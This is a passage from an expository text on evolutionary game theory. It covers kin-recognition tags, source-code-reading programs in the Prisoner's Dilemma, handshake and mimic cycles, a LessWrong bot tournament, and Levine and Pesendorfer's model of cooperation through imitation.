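A similar problem arises when animals recognise relatives by an inherited marker, or tag. In 1986 Ross Crozier argued that if animals help others that share their tag, selection favours the most common tag. Animals with a common tag meet more animals that recognise and help them, so common tags spread and rare ones disappear (Scott, Grafen and West 2022, *Multiple social encounters can eliminate Crozier's paradox and stabilise genetic kin recognition*). Once everyone has the same tag, it no longer distinguishes relatives from strangers.

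Text variants disappear for the same reason, but the consequences are different. An animal's tag can be separate from its tendency to help, so a cheat can carry the common tag and receive help without giving any. A program that defects must have a different text from one that cooperates, so a population of programs with a single text can still recognise defectors. The loss of variety therefore does no harm in itself to exact-copy programs, but it matters which text survives.

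Many species still have a great variety of tags. Colonies of the sea squirt *Botryllus schlosseri* fuse their blood vessels if they share at least one variant of a particular gene, and reject each other otherwise. According to *Histocompatibility in Botryllus schlosseri and the origins of adaptive immunity*, most populations have more than 300 variants of this gene, so something must be protecting rare tags in nature.

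Crozier suggested that tags also have another function that favours rarity, such as resisting parasites that adapt to the most common hosts. Scott, Grafen and West (2023), in *Host–parasite coevolution and the stability of genetic kin recognition*, modelled this idea and found that it works directly only if parasites adapt quickly and do at least moderate harm. Otherwise selection by parasites is too slow or too weak to protect rare tags, or it makes tags swing between rare and common. Using a resistance gene for recognition can also leave animals more vulnerable to parasites. *Crozier's paradox revisited* examines another explanation, that animals choose mates with tags unlike their own.

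Alan Grafen proposed that recognition could favour rare tags. Two animals with the same rare tag are probably related, just as two people with a rare surname probably are, so a rare tag is a better guide to whom to help. Cheats do well among animals with a common tag, because many strangers share it. But François Rousset and Denis Roze found that the advantage of having a rare tag is usually smaller than the advantage of being recognised more often, so selection still favours common tags.

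Earlier models assumed that an animal whose partner had a different tag lost its chance to interact. In the 2022 model by Scott and colleagues, it leaves that partner and tries another with probability α. If α is 1 and searching doesn't reduce fitness, animals with rare tags eventually find a match, and common tags lose their advantage. Grafen's effect then favours rare tags, and variety in tags survives wherever selection favours helping relatives over helping everyone or no one.

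In one case, recognition remained stable in more than half of the conditions that favoured it, even though animals with the rarest tags lost up to nine times as much from searching for a partner as from helping one. But α has to be high. Scott later compared the known solutions in simpler models in *Crozier's paradox and kin recognition*, and concluded that only repeated encounters produce reliable, highly cooperative recognition without restrictive assumptions.

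Searching would help exact-copy programs as well. If each program could leave an opponent with a different text in the same way, a text with share *x* would find a match with probability *x*/(1 − α(1 − *x*)). At a share of 10%, this probability is 10% without searching, 53% if α is 0.9 and 92% if α is 0.99. With α at 0.99, text B could displace text A once B's share reached about 1%, instead of a third. But in the usual program game, programs can't choose whom they play.

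### Ignoring harmless differences

Programs could also compare texts less strictly, by deleting comments and extra spaces from both texts and renaming their variables according to a fixed scheme before checking for identity. Copies that differ only in these respects would then cooperate, so errors in comments would do no harm. In the copying-error table, a 300-character program with 100 characters of comments would be as safe as a 200-character program, and its established share would rise from 46% to 69%.

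But the programmer must know which differences are harmless. In Python, for example, indentation determines which lines belong to a condition. Unindenting the line that chooses defection can turn a conditional cooperator into a program that always defects, and a comparison that ignored all spacing would still accept the changed program as a copy.

Many rewrites also change more than the layout. *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (2025) tests language models with rewrites such as swapping the two branches of a condition. An exact-copy program can be written as "if the texts match, cooperate; otherwise defect" or as "if the texts differ, defect; otherwise cooperate". The two versions follow the same rule, but removing spaces and comments doesn't make them identical. *EquiBench* (2025), another test for language models, includes a pair of programs that compute the same numbers,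 one with a loop and the other by calling itself repeatedly. Renaming variables wouldn't make their texts match.

Looser comparisons accept more harmless rewrites of a program, but they also accept more programs that behave differently. *ScratchLens* (2026) compared methods for checking whether programs in Scratch, a visual programming language for beginners, behave alike. Comparing the programs' structure accepted no defective programs but rejected 182 harmless rewrites. Methods based only on the kinds of instruction in a program accepted between 17 and 43 defective programs, and running the programs on test cases accepted 28. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a program that rejects a harmless rewrite loses a payoff of 2, while one that mistakes a defector for a copy loses 1 and gives the defector 3.

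No method can decide correctly, for every pair of programs, whether they behave alike. To see why, take any program *P* and build a player that works as follows:

```
count the characters in the opponent's text
run P for that many steps
if P has finished:
    cooperate
otherwise:
    defect
```

This player always reaches a decision. If *P* never finishes, the player defects against everyone, like DefectBot. If *P* finishes, the player cooperates with every opponent whose text is long enough. A method that could always determine whether this player behaves like DefectBot could therefore determine whether any given program *P* finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this for every program.

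Rice's theorem extends this result to every property of what programs compute, except those that all programs have or that none have. Cooper and colleagues wanted their programs to detect whether an opponent's action depended on its private random numbers. By Rice's theorem, no program can always determine this, so theirs check instead whether the opponent reads those numbers at all.

Despite these results, a program can still recognise particular rewrites, or decide equivalence in a restricted programming language. *Functionally Equivalent or Not?* (2026) makes the problem manageable by specifying in advance which inputs matter, which behaviour to compare and how long the programs may run. In a program game, every possible opponent is an input, so a program that passes a limited set of tests may still defect against other opponents. A cautious program can defect whenever it can't establish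 that its opponent is equivalent, which protects it from exploitation but means it fails to recognise some equivalent programs. It can also drop the equivalence requirement and use proof or simulation to check only whether its opponent will cooperate.

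## Recognition signals that defectors can copy

A program can avoid the fragility of exact comparison by looking for a badge, meaning a mark that leaves the rest of the text free. The badge might be a particular line in a comment:

```
if the opponent's text contains the line "# member of the club":
    cooperate
otherwise:
    defect
```

Many differently worded programs can carry this line and cooperate with one another. But a program that consists of only this line and an instruction to defect receives cooperation from all of them without cooperating in return.

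A defector cannot fool a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, because any program that passes the test is a copy and behaves like one. A badge is a reliable sign of cooperation only while the programs that carry it happen to cooperate. Matching only part of a program's text, such as its first fifty lines, has the same weakness if the remaining lines can change the program's action.

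### The cycle of handshakes and mimics

In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, let a handshake cooperator be a strategy that gives a signal, cooperates with opponents that give it too, and defects against everyone else. A mimic gives the signal and always defects. The row player's payoffs are:

| | DefectBot | Handshake cooperator | Mimic |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DefectBot** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Handshake cooperator** | 0 | 2 | −1 |
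| **Mimic** | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Like exact-copy programs, handshake cooperators can invade a population of DefectBots. Once they are common, a mimic, which gives the signal and then defects, earns 3 from nearly everyone it meets. Players that give the signal play the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma with each other, so a mimic earns 1 more against any of them than a handshake cooperator would.

In the replicator model, handshake cooperation collapses much faster than it arises. Mimics grow from a share of 0.001 to one half among handshake cooperators in 6.9 units of time, because they have their full advantage even when rare. Handshake cooperators, like exact-copy programs, take 502 units to grow from 0.001 to one half among DefectBots.

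Once the mimics have taken over, every program gives the signal and defects. A handshake cooperator with the old signal would lose 1 in almost every meeting. But a mutant with a new signal would defect against the mimics, which don't give that signal, and cooperate only with its own kind. Cooperation can then spread again until a mimic of the new signal appears.

The cycle needs a supply of unused signals. Old signals can become unused again if signalling slightly reduces a player's payoff. For mimics that meet only other defectors, the signal lowers their payoff and brings no benefit, so DefectBots that don't send it replace them.

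The share of time the population spends cooperating depends on how often each kind of mutant appears and how likely it is to take over. In the Moran process with 100 members, a lone handshake cooperator with a new signal takes over a population of defectors with probability 0.098, the same as an exact-copy program. A lone mimic takes over a population of handshake cooperators with probability 0.26. If mutations are rare and the two kinds of mutant appear equally often, the population cooperates about 27% of the time.

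However, mimics may arise more easily than new handshakes. Changing one instruction turns a handshake cooperator into a mimic, while a new handshake needs both a new signal and a test for it. If mimics arise ten times as often, the population cooperates less than 4% of the time.

Wiseman and Yilankaya studied this cycle in a 1999 working paper and found that cooperation occurs half the time on average as mutations become extremely rare. One would expect this if the two kinds of mutant were equally common and a single mutant of the right kind always took over, because the population would then wait equally long in each state. In the version published in 2001, they summarised the result more cautiously, as cooperation for "a positive fraction of the time".

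The working paper also reports simulations with more frequent mutations, in which cooperation can last for long periods. Cooperation generally does better when mutual cooperation yields a much higher payoff than mutual defection and when exploiting a cooperator adds little to that payoff. But in some cases, surprisingly, a larger reward for exploitation led to more cooperation.

### Cooperation between agents with similar tags

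A well-known simulation in *Evolution of cooperation without reciprocity* (Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod, 2001) seemed to show that cooperation based on arbitrary marks could survive at a high level. Each of its 100 agents had a tolerance and a tag, which was a number between 0 and 1. In each generation, every agent had a few chances to donate to randomly chosen others. A donation reduced the donor's payoff by 0.1 and raised the recipient's by 1, so two agents who could each donate to the other faced a Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent donated if its tag differed from the recipient's by no more than its own tolerance.

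The simulation produced the next generation by comparing each agent with a randomly chosen other and copying whichever had the higher score. One copy in ten received a new random tag, and one in ten had its tolerance changed by a small random amount, with a minimum of zero.

With three chances to donate per generation, agents donated 73.6% of the time, averaged over 30 runs of 30,000 generations. The rate was below 5% with one or two chances. With ten it was 79.2%, close to the highest rate one could expect, since both agents have kept their inherited tags in only about 81% of pairs. With three chances, the rate stayed above 73% when the cost of donating was 0.3 or less, then fell to 60% at a cost of 0.4 and 2% at 0.6.

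The donation rate was high on average, but it collapsed repeatedly. A group of agents with nearly identical tags would grow to 75–80% of the population by donating to one another. Their tolerance then drifted upward, because being too tolerant did little harm when no other group had a similar tag. Eventually a mutant appeared with a tag close enough to receive their donations but a tolerance too low to return them. Its descendants multiplied, and the donation rate fell. But those descendants shared a tag and so donated to each other, and the rate recovered as they replaced the old group. In one typical run this happened at generations 226 and 356.

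In *Does similarity breed cooperation?*, Roberts and Sherratt (2002) objected that the recovery was built into the rules. Tolerance could not fall below zero, so an agent always donated to another with exactly the same tag. Cheats could refuse agents with slightly different tags, but never their own copies. They reran the simulation, changing only the minimum tolerance, which they set just below zero so that an agent could refuse everyone. The donation rate dropped from 73.6% to 1.48%.

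In their reply, Riolo and colleagues accepted the new result but blamed the way mutation worked in the changed model. The original settings show how strong this effect could be. A newly dominant group had an average tolerance of about 0.01, and random changes to tolerance had a standard deviation of 0.01, so about 16% of those changes would push such an agent's tolerance below zero. Because mutation changed the tolerance of one copy in ten, a group of 80 would produce, on average, more than one agent per generation that never donates.

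Riolo and colleagues found that cooperation could return when mutation produced fewer of these agents, or when a separate trait controlled whether an agent ever donated. They gave no donation rates for these versions and said the amount of cooperation depended on many factors. They also distinguished the stability of one group from the amount of cooperation in the whole population, since defectors can invade any particular group, but another group with a different tag can then replace it. Wiseman and Yilankaya describe the same cycle. In both models, the outcome depends on whether new groups form faster than defectors destroy them.

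Edmonds and Hales (2003), in *Replication, Replication and Replication*, rebuilt the simulation and found that it depended on other details too. In one version, agents donated only if their tags differed by strictly less than the donor's tolerance, so an agent with zero tolerance refused even its own copies. In another, each tag changed very slightly whenever an agent was copied. With three chances to donate and a cost of 0.1, the donation rates compare as follows:

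| Version of the simulation | Donation rate |
|---|---|
| Original | 73.6% |
| Tolerance can fall below zero | 1.48% |
| Tags must differ by strictly less than the tolerance | 0% |
| Small errors in copying tags | 1.5–5.1%, depending on how ties are settled |

Tolerance itself contributed little. When Edmonds and Hales fixed it at zero, so that agents donated only to those with identical tags, the donation rate was still 75.3% if ties between equal scores were settled at random. They concluded that the model shows only that cooperation can evolve if agents must donate to others with the same tag and groups can copy their tags exactly, which is a narrower result than its title suggests. These agents are much like exact-copy programs, with a tag in place of the text. They cooperate reliably because the model's rules exclude mimics, and, as with exact-copy programs, small copying errors ruin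 their cooperation.

The result depended on how ties were settled. If an agent with an equal score always kept its place, the donation rate with zero tolerance was 0% instead of 75.3%. This is probably because an agent with a unique tag earns no more than its neighbours, so it can gain a first partner with the same tag only by being copied at random. A lone exact-copy program among DefectBots has the same problem.

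### When players can observe preferences

A tag does not predict how its bearer will behave unless something ties the two together. In another line of research, players observe what drives their opponents' behaviour. In *Evolution of Preferences*, Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) let preferences evolve instead of actions. People act on their preferences, but how many descendants they have depends on the game's payoffs, which need not match those preferences. Someone might prefer cooperating with a like-minded person even though defecting would yield a higher payoff.

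If players can observe each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma used here means mutual cooperation. The argument resembles Robson's handshake, with preferences in place of the signal. If preferences are hidden, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the underlying game. In that case every strict equilibrium (one in which any player who changes strategy alone does worse) is stable, including mutual defection.

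Dekel and colleagues found that, for outcomes in which nobody randomises, these conclusions mostly still hold when players can almost always, or almost never, observe each other's preferences. But even a tiny chance of observation can make an inefficient strict equilibrium unstable. Suppose each player independently has a probability *p* of learning the other's preferences, and mutants cooperate only when they learn that they have met another mutant. When two mutants meet, each gains 3 with probability *p* and loses 1 with probability *p*, for an average gain of 2*p*. Against residents they always defect and lose nothing. They therefore spread among defectors by the same equation as exact-copy programs, but at *p* times the speed.

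Cooperating mutants can invade a population of defectors even if they rarely recognize each other, but only if recognition is reliable when it occurs. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, showed that if signals about preferences are almost uninformative, all strict equilibria are stable however often players receive the signals. For example, suppose 1% of the population are mutants and a signal identifies a player's type correctly 51% of the time. An opponent who appears to be a mutant is one only about 1.04% of the time, so a mutant who cooperated on this evidence would almost always be helping a defector.

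### Shared code in the Darwin Game

*The Darwin Game* (2020) was a tournament on the forum LessWrong in which entrants tried to build a test that no mimic could pass. The organiser, lsusr, gave each entrant 100 copies of their program and paired the programs at random. On every turn, both programs named a whole number from 0 to 5. If the numbers added up to 5 or less, each program scored its own number, and otherwise both scored nothing. Two programs could average 2.5 each by taking turns to name 3 while the other named 2. A program's share of all the points became its share of the population in the next round.

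The game was a repeated bargaining problem rather than a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, but programs could read their opponents' source code. An entrant called Vanilla_cabs proposed an alliance that relied on this ability. In an earlier version of the game, allies had recognised each other and attacked outsiders, but a member who cooperated with both sides had exploited the other allies. Vanilla_cabs hoped to prevent this by having each member submit the same program, CloneBot, which would check that its opponent's code matched its own.

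Members wanted a chance to win individually, so the check let each one add a "payload" of private code that was supposed to run only from round 90, after the alliance had eliminated everyone else. Until round 90, clones would share points with one another and become increasingly aggressive toward outsiders. The check required the code before the payload to be identical, after some tidying of the text. From there on, it required only that every line after the start of the payload be indented by at least eight spaces, which was meant to keep members from adding instructions outside the payload.

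Another entrant, Measure, had warned that someone might get past the check. Ten entrants joined, including Multicore, who intended to betray the others. After more than eight hours of work, Multicore found a rarely used character that the tidying step treated as the end of a line but Python did not. Multicore replaced the ordinary line breaks with this character, starting from a comment in the shared code. The tidied text still matched, but when the program ran, Python treated the rest of the shared code as part of that comment, skipped it and ran Multicore's own instructions.

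The trick worked only because the check treated different characters as equivalent and Multicore could put different behaviour in the payload. Comparing the complete, untidied text exactly would have stopped it, but would also have prevented members from having private payloads.

Eight members submitted working clones and one submitted nothing. All eight died out by round 49, so their payloads never ran. Multicore's program took the lead between rounds 21 and 40 and was eventually the only program left, as lsusr reported in *The Darwin Game—Conclusion* (2020).

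Multicore's program shared points fairly with the clones, whereas a mimic in the Prisoner's Dilemma exploits handshake cooperators. A commenter on *The Darwin Game—Rounds 21-500* explained that the program gained because the clones attacked outsiders while it cooperated with both sides. One clique member thought the alliance had probably been instrumental in the program's victory.

It is hard to tell how much the mimicry contributed, because Multicore had also persuaded two people to enter simple programs that gave his program extra points. The rules also automatically awarded full points when a program met its own copy, so any early lead tended to grow. Entrants wondered whether small changes, such as playing 101 turns per pairing instead of 100, would have produced a different winner.

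Two faulty runs give a little more evidence. In one, lsusr had disqualified a program by mistake. Multicore's program won again, and all the clones were gone by round 60. In the other, an error gave each program its own previous move instead of its opponent's, and a clone won.

The tournament also had no mutation. People wrote all the programs before it began and could not add new ones after the clones started to lose. It could therefore show a mimic outliving the programs that accepted it, but not whether a new alliance with a better check would have followed.

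## Selection by imitation, with perfect and imperfect recognition

In the cycle of handshakes and mimics, cooperation keeps appearing and collapsing. The economists David Levine and Wolfgang Pesendorfer studied what a population does in the very long run when new strategies arrive only very rarely. In *The Evolution of Cooperation Through Imitation* (2001), they proved that if players always recognise others who use their own strategy, the population spends almost all its time in full cooperation. The journal version, published under the same title in 2007, keeps this conclusion for perfect recognition and adds that imperfect recognition leads to less efficient outcomes.

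In this model, a strategy is a rule of thumb that a player applies in many situations, because choosing afresh each time would take too much effort. Other people can partly predict it from the player's past behaviour, language or gestures. For example, someone who rarely lies may blush when lying. Each player receives a signal about the opponent before choosing an action. A strategy therefore influences the signals that other players receive and determines the player's own action after each signal. A program's text does both in a program game, but the players in this model need not be programs that read source code.

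### How players change strategy

The population has *m* players and a finite list of possible strategies. At each step, one randomly chosen player revises their strategy in one of three ways:

- Usually, the player adopts whichever strategy earns the most among those in use, and chooses at random if several tie.
- With a small probability *C*ε, where *C* is a constant, the player copies a random member of the population, however badly that member is doing. This is blind imitation.
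- With a much smaller probability ε^*n*, the player picks a strategy from the complete list, and every strategy is equally likely. This is innovation.

Levine and Pesendorfer assume that *n* is greater than *m*, so when ε is small enough, all the players are more likely to change strategy by blind imitation, one after another, than a single player is to innovate. Only innovation can introduce a new strategy, so a population in which everyone uses the same strategy doesn't change until somebody innovates. A mixed population normally returns to a single strategy long before the next innovation, and the share of time the population spends in mixed states approaches zero as ε does.

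A state is stochastically stable if the population still spends a lasting share of its time there. Such states can be found by counting the unlikely events needed to move the population from one state to another, a method from two 1993 papers, one by Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob and the other by Peyton Young. When such events are very rare, a change that needs even one more of them takes far longer, so the population spends most of its time in states that are easy to reach and hard to leave.

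### Counting imitations

Levine and Pesendorfer say that strategy *s* beats strategy *s*′ if *s* earns strictly more than *s*′ whenever at least half the players, but not all, use *s* and the rest use *s*′.

Suppose 100 players all use *s* and one of them innovates to *s*′. Players who look for the most successful strategy will choose *s*, so *s*′ can spread only by blind imitation until it earns more than *s*. Because *s* still earns more when the population is evenly split, *s*′ needs at least 51 users, which requires one innovator and at least 50 blind imitators. If all the players start with *s*′ instead, *s* needs at most 50 users to earn more, which requires one innovator and at most 49 blind imitators.

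Each blind imitation has a probability proportional to ε, so even a difference of one imitation makes the switch to *s* increasingly likely relative to the switch away from it as ε shrinks. If *s* beats every other strategy on the list and the population is large enough, the share of time the population spends using *s* approaches 100%.

This lets exact-copy programs leave a poor agreement. Suppose they have settled on text A, whose copies earn 1 from each other, when copies of text B would earn 2. Copies of B earn more than copies of A once they make up over a third of the population. Among 100 programs, a switch from A to B therefore takes 33 blind imitations after the innovation, while a switch back takes 66.

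In a population of ten, where one revision in ten is a blind imitation, a lone B among A programs takes over about once in 2,100 attempts, and a lone A among B programs about once in 15 million. If players innovate equally often in both directions, the population spends about 7,000 times as long with B as with A.

The exact-copy program has an even greater advantage over DefectBot. A lone exact-copy program among DefectBots earns no less than they do, so it can spread without blind imitation. For DefectBot to replace a population of exact-copy programs, nearly all of them would have to switch to DefectBot by blind imitation.

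Comparing strategies two at a time may be too weak a test, because a third strategy could change the result. Suppose half the population uses the exact-copy program and the other half uses one that cooperates with DefectBot but defects against exact-copy programs. DefectBot would earn 1.5 on average in this population, while the exact-copy programs would earn 1. The exact-copy program therefore fails a stricter test called ½-dominance, which requires a strategy to be the best choice whenever at least half the population uses it.

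In Levine and Pesendorfer's model, the program that helps DefectBot doesn't matter, because it does badly against exact-copy programs and disappears before anyone introduces DefectBot. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, a similar program could keep populations at full defection only because all the programs were present from the start.

### Cooperation with perfect recognition

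Suppose players receive a particular signal if and only if they meet someone with their own strategy. Levine and Pesendorfer consider a strategy that responds to this signal with the action that is best for both players if both choose it. Against anyone else, it takes an action that guarantees it a payoff at least as high as the opponent's. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the strategy therefore cooperates with players who share it and defects against everyone else, as the exact-copy program does.

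The exact-copy strategy is provably stochastically stable in a broad class of games. Any other strategy that persists for a lasting share of the time must earn as much against its own kind as the exact-copy strategy does against its own, and the two must earn the same when they meet. Mutual defection therefore disappears in the long run, even though it remains an equilibrium.

The strategy's action against outsiders may not be in its user's immediate interest. If a game lets a player harm an opponent by accepting a loss, the strategy does so as long as the opponent loses more, because a strategy spreads by earning more than its rival, even if both earn less than they could.

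Levine and Pesendorfer point out that several versions of the strategy may differ only in irrelevant details and so fail to recognise each other, like text variants of an exact-copy program. Each version prevails for some share of the time. An observer would normally see everyone using the same version, with occasional brief conflicts while the population switches to another. Among 100 exact-copy programs, a new wording needs 49 blind imitations to become as common as the old one. At that point the average payoff has fallen from 2 to 1.

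The same counting method shows that a more tolerant program can do worse than an exact-copy program. Suppose the list also includes a conditional cooperator that cooperates with any program that cooperates with it, including CooperateBot. The two programs earn the same in every mixture, so CooperateBot can replace the conditional cooperator after one innovation and no blind imitations. Exact-copy programs can then replace CooperateBot just as easily, because they exploit it. But an exact-copy program is hard to replace, even with another version of itself. So although the conditional cooperator cooperates fully and doesn't depend on one exact wording, its share of the time falls to zero as ε shrinks.

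### How accurate recognition must be

To study imperfect recognition, Levine and Pesendorfer use games in which each action *a* gives the other player a benefit *b*(*a*) and costs the player who takes it *c*(*a*). Let *p* be the probability of receiving signal *y* from someone with the same strategy, and *q* the probability of receiving it from someone with a different one. These probabilities are the same for all strategies. In the long run, only strategies that respond to each signal *y* with the action that maximises the following expression keep a share of the time:

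(*p* − *q*)*b*(*a*) − (*p* + *q*)*c*(*a*)

The expression measures how an action affects a strategy's lead over a rival when each has half the population. The benefit goes to the strategy's own users in proportion to *p*, which increases the lead, and to the rival's users in proportion to *q*, which reduces it. The strategy's users bear the cost in both cases.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, cooperating has a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, while defecting has neither. Suppose the signal is either "same" or "different" and is correct with probability *g*, whichever kind of opponent a player meets. After the signal "same", *p* is *g* and *q* is 1 − *g*, so the expression for cooperating is

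3(2*g* − 1) − 1

This is positive only if *g* is greater than 2/3. For other benefits and costs, the threshold is ½(1 + *c*/*b*), so recognition must be more accurate when the cost is larger relative to the benefit. Players who receive the signal "different" defect at any accuracy of at least one half.

If recognition is 70% accurate, players cooperate when the signal is "same" and defect when it is "different". Everyone normally uses the same strategy, so every "different" signal is a mistake, but players still defect 30% of the time and earn 1.4 on average instead of 2. They act as if half the population used a rival strategy. A strategy that ignored "different" signals would always cooperate, making it CooperateBot, and DefectBot would beat it.

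The next table shows the model's results for a strategy that cooperates after "same" and defects after "different". The middle column gives the population share at which this strategy earns as much as DefectBot, and the last column gives the long-run average payoff.

| Accuracy | Share needed against DefectBot | Long-run payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100% | 0 |
| 65% | 58% | 0 |
| 70% | 38% | 1.4 |
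| 80% | 17% | 1.6 |
| 90% | 6% | 1.8 |
| 99% | 0.5% | 1.98 |
| 100% | 0% | 2 |

The long-run payoff jumps from 0 to about 1.33 as accuracy rises past 2/3, because the cooperating strategy then needs less than half the population to earn more than DefectBot. Any error in recognition also means that the exact-copy program needs luck to spread from a tiny share. At 90% accuracy, a rare cooperator mistakes one DefectBot in ten for its own kind, and it meets its own kind too seldom to make up the loss. Among 100 players, it needs to be imitated six times without regard to payoff before it earns more than DefectBot.

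### Equilibria that selection rejects

When recognition accuracy *g* is between 60% and about 67%, cooperation is an equilibrium in Levine and Pesendorfer's model, but defection replaces it in the long run. If everyone cooperates after "same" and defects after "different", each player earns 2*g*. A player who switches to always defecting earns 3(1 − *g*), because opponents mistake the defector for one of their own with probability 1 − *g*. Nobody gains by switching if *g* is at least 60%. At 65%, cooperators earn 1.3 and a lone defector earns 1.05, but defectors earn more than cooperators once they exceed about 42% of the population.

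This calculation follows an example in Block and Levine's *Codes of Conduct, Private Information and Repeated Games* (2015), which uses slightly different payoffs. The paper is part of a line of work that extends Levine and Pesendorfer's games to more players and to players in different roles. When roles differ, "using the same strategy" has no obvious meaning, so each player chooses a *code of conduct*, which describes how everyone should act after each signal. Two players agree if they have chosen the same code, even if it assigns them different actions.

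Block and Levine (2016), in *A folk theorem with codes of conduct and communication*, show that if players always detect when another player uses a different code, codes of conduct can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least the minimax payoff. With more than two players, it is enough that at least two others observe each player and that all players can make public announcements. If only one player observed a cheater, the cheater could accuse that player in return, and the others would not know whom to punish.

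These theorems show that equilibria exist, as Tennenholtz's did for program equilibrium. They allow an even wider range of outcomes if players can coordinate through a shared random signal. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a code under which everyone ignores the signals and defects is also an equilibrium. Levine and Pesendorfer can select among the equilibria because they consider a simpler class of games and specify how players change strategy.

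Block and Levine also find that repeated play can make up for weak recognition. Suppose two players meet for ten rounds, and the signal "different" never appears when they have the same code. A player who plans to cheat in the last round risks that the opponent will receive the signal "different" and defect from the beginning. On the payoffs used here, a 4.5% chance of detection is enough to deter that plan, compared with 33% in a single round. For *T* rounds, where *T* is two or more, the chance must be at least 1/(2*T* + 2).

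An earlier version of the work, Block and Levine's *Codes of Conduct, Private Information, and Repeated Games* (2012), includes a short script in the Windows command language as an example of a code of conduct. The script compares its own file with its opponent's and cooperates only if they are identical. The paper also suggests that a program with limited resources might compare only a random sample of lines, which would make recognition imperfect.

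For example, suppose a defecting mimic differs from a 1,000-line program in one line. An exact copy always passes the comparison, while the mimic fails with a probability equal to the fraction of lines checked. Cooperation is an equilibrium if the program checks at least 334 lines. But under Levine and Pesendorfer's rule, the program must check more than 500 for cooperation to win against the mimic in the long run.

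### Disguise and hostility

Levine and Pesendorfer also let strategies differ in how well they recognise others and how easily others recognise them. A strategy has an advantage if it learns more about each rival than the rival learns about it. Selection can therefore favour strategies that are harder to recognise, as well as strategies that are better at recognising others.

The most damaging example adds a strategy that can pass for any other. Its users learn nothing about their opponents and always take the action that sacrifices the least of their own payoff, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma is defection. Everyone who meets such a player receives the signal that identifies their own kind. If exact-copy programs and these impostors each make up half the population, the impostors earn 1.5 on average and the exact-copy programs earn 0.5. In the long run, the population spends its time only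 on strategies that always defect, so cooperation disappears.

A mimic that copies one particular handshake does less damage, because cooperators can start again with a new signal. A new signal doesn't help against an impostor that can pass for strategies no one has used before. In a program game, such an impostor would have to display one text and run another.

Imperfect recognition can also leave everyone worse off than no recognition. Levine and Pesendorfer show this with a trading game in which players can cooperate, refuse to trade, or act with hostility. A player's own action does not reduce their payoff if they refuse. Hostility reduces it, but harms the other player more, and cooperating reduces it by more than hostility does. If the players could not recognise each other, nobody would trade and everyone would earn 0.

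To put illustrative numbers on this, suppose cooperating costs 3 and gives the other player 5, while hostility costs 1 and takes 5 away. Their rule then gives three different outcomes:

- Below 60% accuracy, nobody trades and everyone earns 0.
- Between 60% and 80%, players refuse to trade after "same" and are hostile after "different". At 70%, they lose 1.8 on average.
- Above 80%, players cooperate after "same" and are hostile after "different". At 90%, they earn 1.2 on average.

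At 70% recognition accuracy, hostility survives because it hurts outsiders more than it hurts the hostile players. Suppose half the population uses the partly hostile strategy and the other half never trades. The hostile players lose 1.25 on average, while those who never trade lose 1.75. Players who copy whoever is doing best therefore become hostile, even though everyone would be better off if no one were.

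The abstract of *The evolution of cooperation through imitation* states that more accurate information leads to more efficient outcomes. In the trading game, however, raising accuracy from 55% to 70% makes everyone poorer. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, players have no action more hostile than defection, so better recognition never reduces the long-run payoff.

### Which assumptions matter

Levine and Pesendorfer's theorems assume a fixed, finite list of strategies. The number of possible program texts is unlimited, so Block and Levine restrict their length when applying the theory to programs. Even so, there are about 10⁵⁹³ possible texts of 300 printable characters, and most are not working programs. If each innovation picked one of these texts at random, even a short cooperative program could take an extremely long time to appear. New programs more often come from small changes to existing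 ones, but innovation in this model does not depend on what players already use.

The model also assumes that imitators copy strategies perfectly. If one copy in a hundred contained an error, new variants would appear far more often than the theorem allows. Imitators can also err in choosing whom to copy. *Imitation dynamics in the repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Ruebeck, 1999) found that cooperation disappeared in the long run when players could confuse successful strategies with inferior ones.

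Other models of imitation lead to different conclusions. Levine and Pesendorfer cite work by Bergin and Lipman showing that the long-run outcome can depend heavily on how likely different kinds of error are. In Bergin and Bernhardt's *Cooperation through imitation* (2009), players choose actions by average past performance. If they remember enough of the past, imitation leads them to cooperate and reach the best outcome that all players can share equally. In a model of social learning by Block, Fudenberg and Levine, a population can favour a mixed equilibrium over a pure one, whereas in Levine and Pesendorfer's model mixed states always disappear.

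The greatest practical difficulty is the waiting time. In the population of ten described above, with ε = 0.1 and *C* = 1, innovation must occur in fewer than one in ten billion revisions. With the smallest whole number allowed for *n*, it occurs in one in 100 billion. If texts A and B are the only strategies, the population takes over 400 trillion revisions on average to move from A to B. With 100 players, even the first innovation would take about 10¹⁰¹ revisions.

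The comparison between A and B doesn't always require innovation to be this rare. A population of ten usually returns to a single text quickly, so the comparison would still be accurate if players innovated once in a million revisions. The switch would then take about four billion revisions. But larger populations need many more blind imitations, so they could still keep a poor agreement for as long as anyone observed them.

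Waiting times can be much shorter if players interact only with their neighbours, because a better strategy can then establish itself in one small group and spread from there. Another version of *The Evolution of Cooperation Through Imitation* also covers a model of this kind, which the economist Glenn Ellison introduced in 1993.

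## Binmore on evolution as the selector of equilibria

Levine and Pesendorfer could name a winning strategy only because they first specified how players imitate and innovate. Ken Binmore has long argued that game theorists need assumptions of this kind. Many games have several equilibria, and Binmore thinks players often can't work out which one to choose by rationality alone.

### Reasoning or trial and error

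Binmore (1987) complained in *Modeling Rational Players* that, for games in which a move can convey information, it was easy to name at least ten rival definitions of equilibrium, each with a serious claim to be the right one. He asked how players would arrive at an equilibrium. In an *eductive* process, they reason about the game and about each other's reasoning. In an *evolutive* process, they adjust by trial and error over many plays, or successful behaviour spreads by imitation or inheritance, and the players need not understand the game.

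Drivers, for example, can't deduce which side of the road to use, because left and right are both equilibria. Each country's history determined which one its drivers use.

Binmore (2007), in *The Origins of Fair Play*, explains why both rational reasoning and evolution lead to Nash equilibria. If reasoning singles out one rational solution, each player knows what the other will do and would be foolish not to make the best reply. An evolutionary process that keeps moving strategies toward higher payoffs can stop only where no such move remains. Biologists can therefore predict behaviour by asking what a rational player would do, even when the animals don't reason. For example, songbirds that sing in early spring are signalling territorial claims and so avoiding fights, without knowing that they are doing so.

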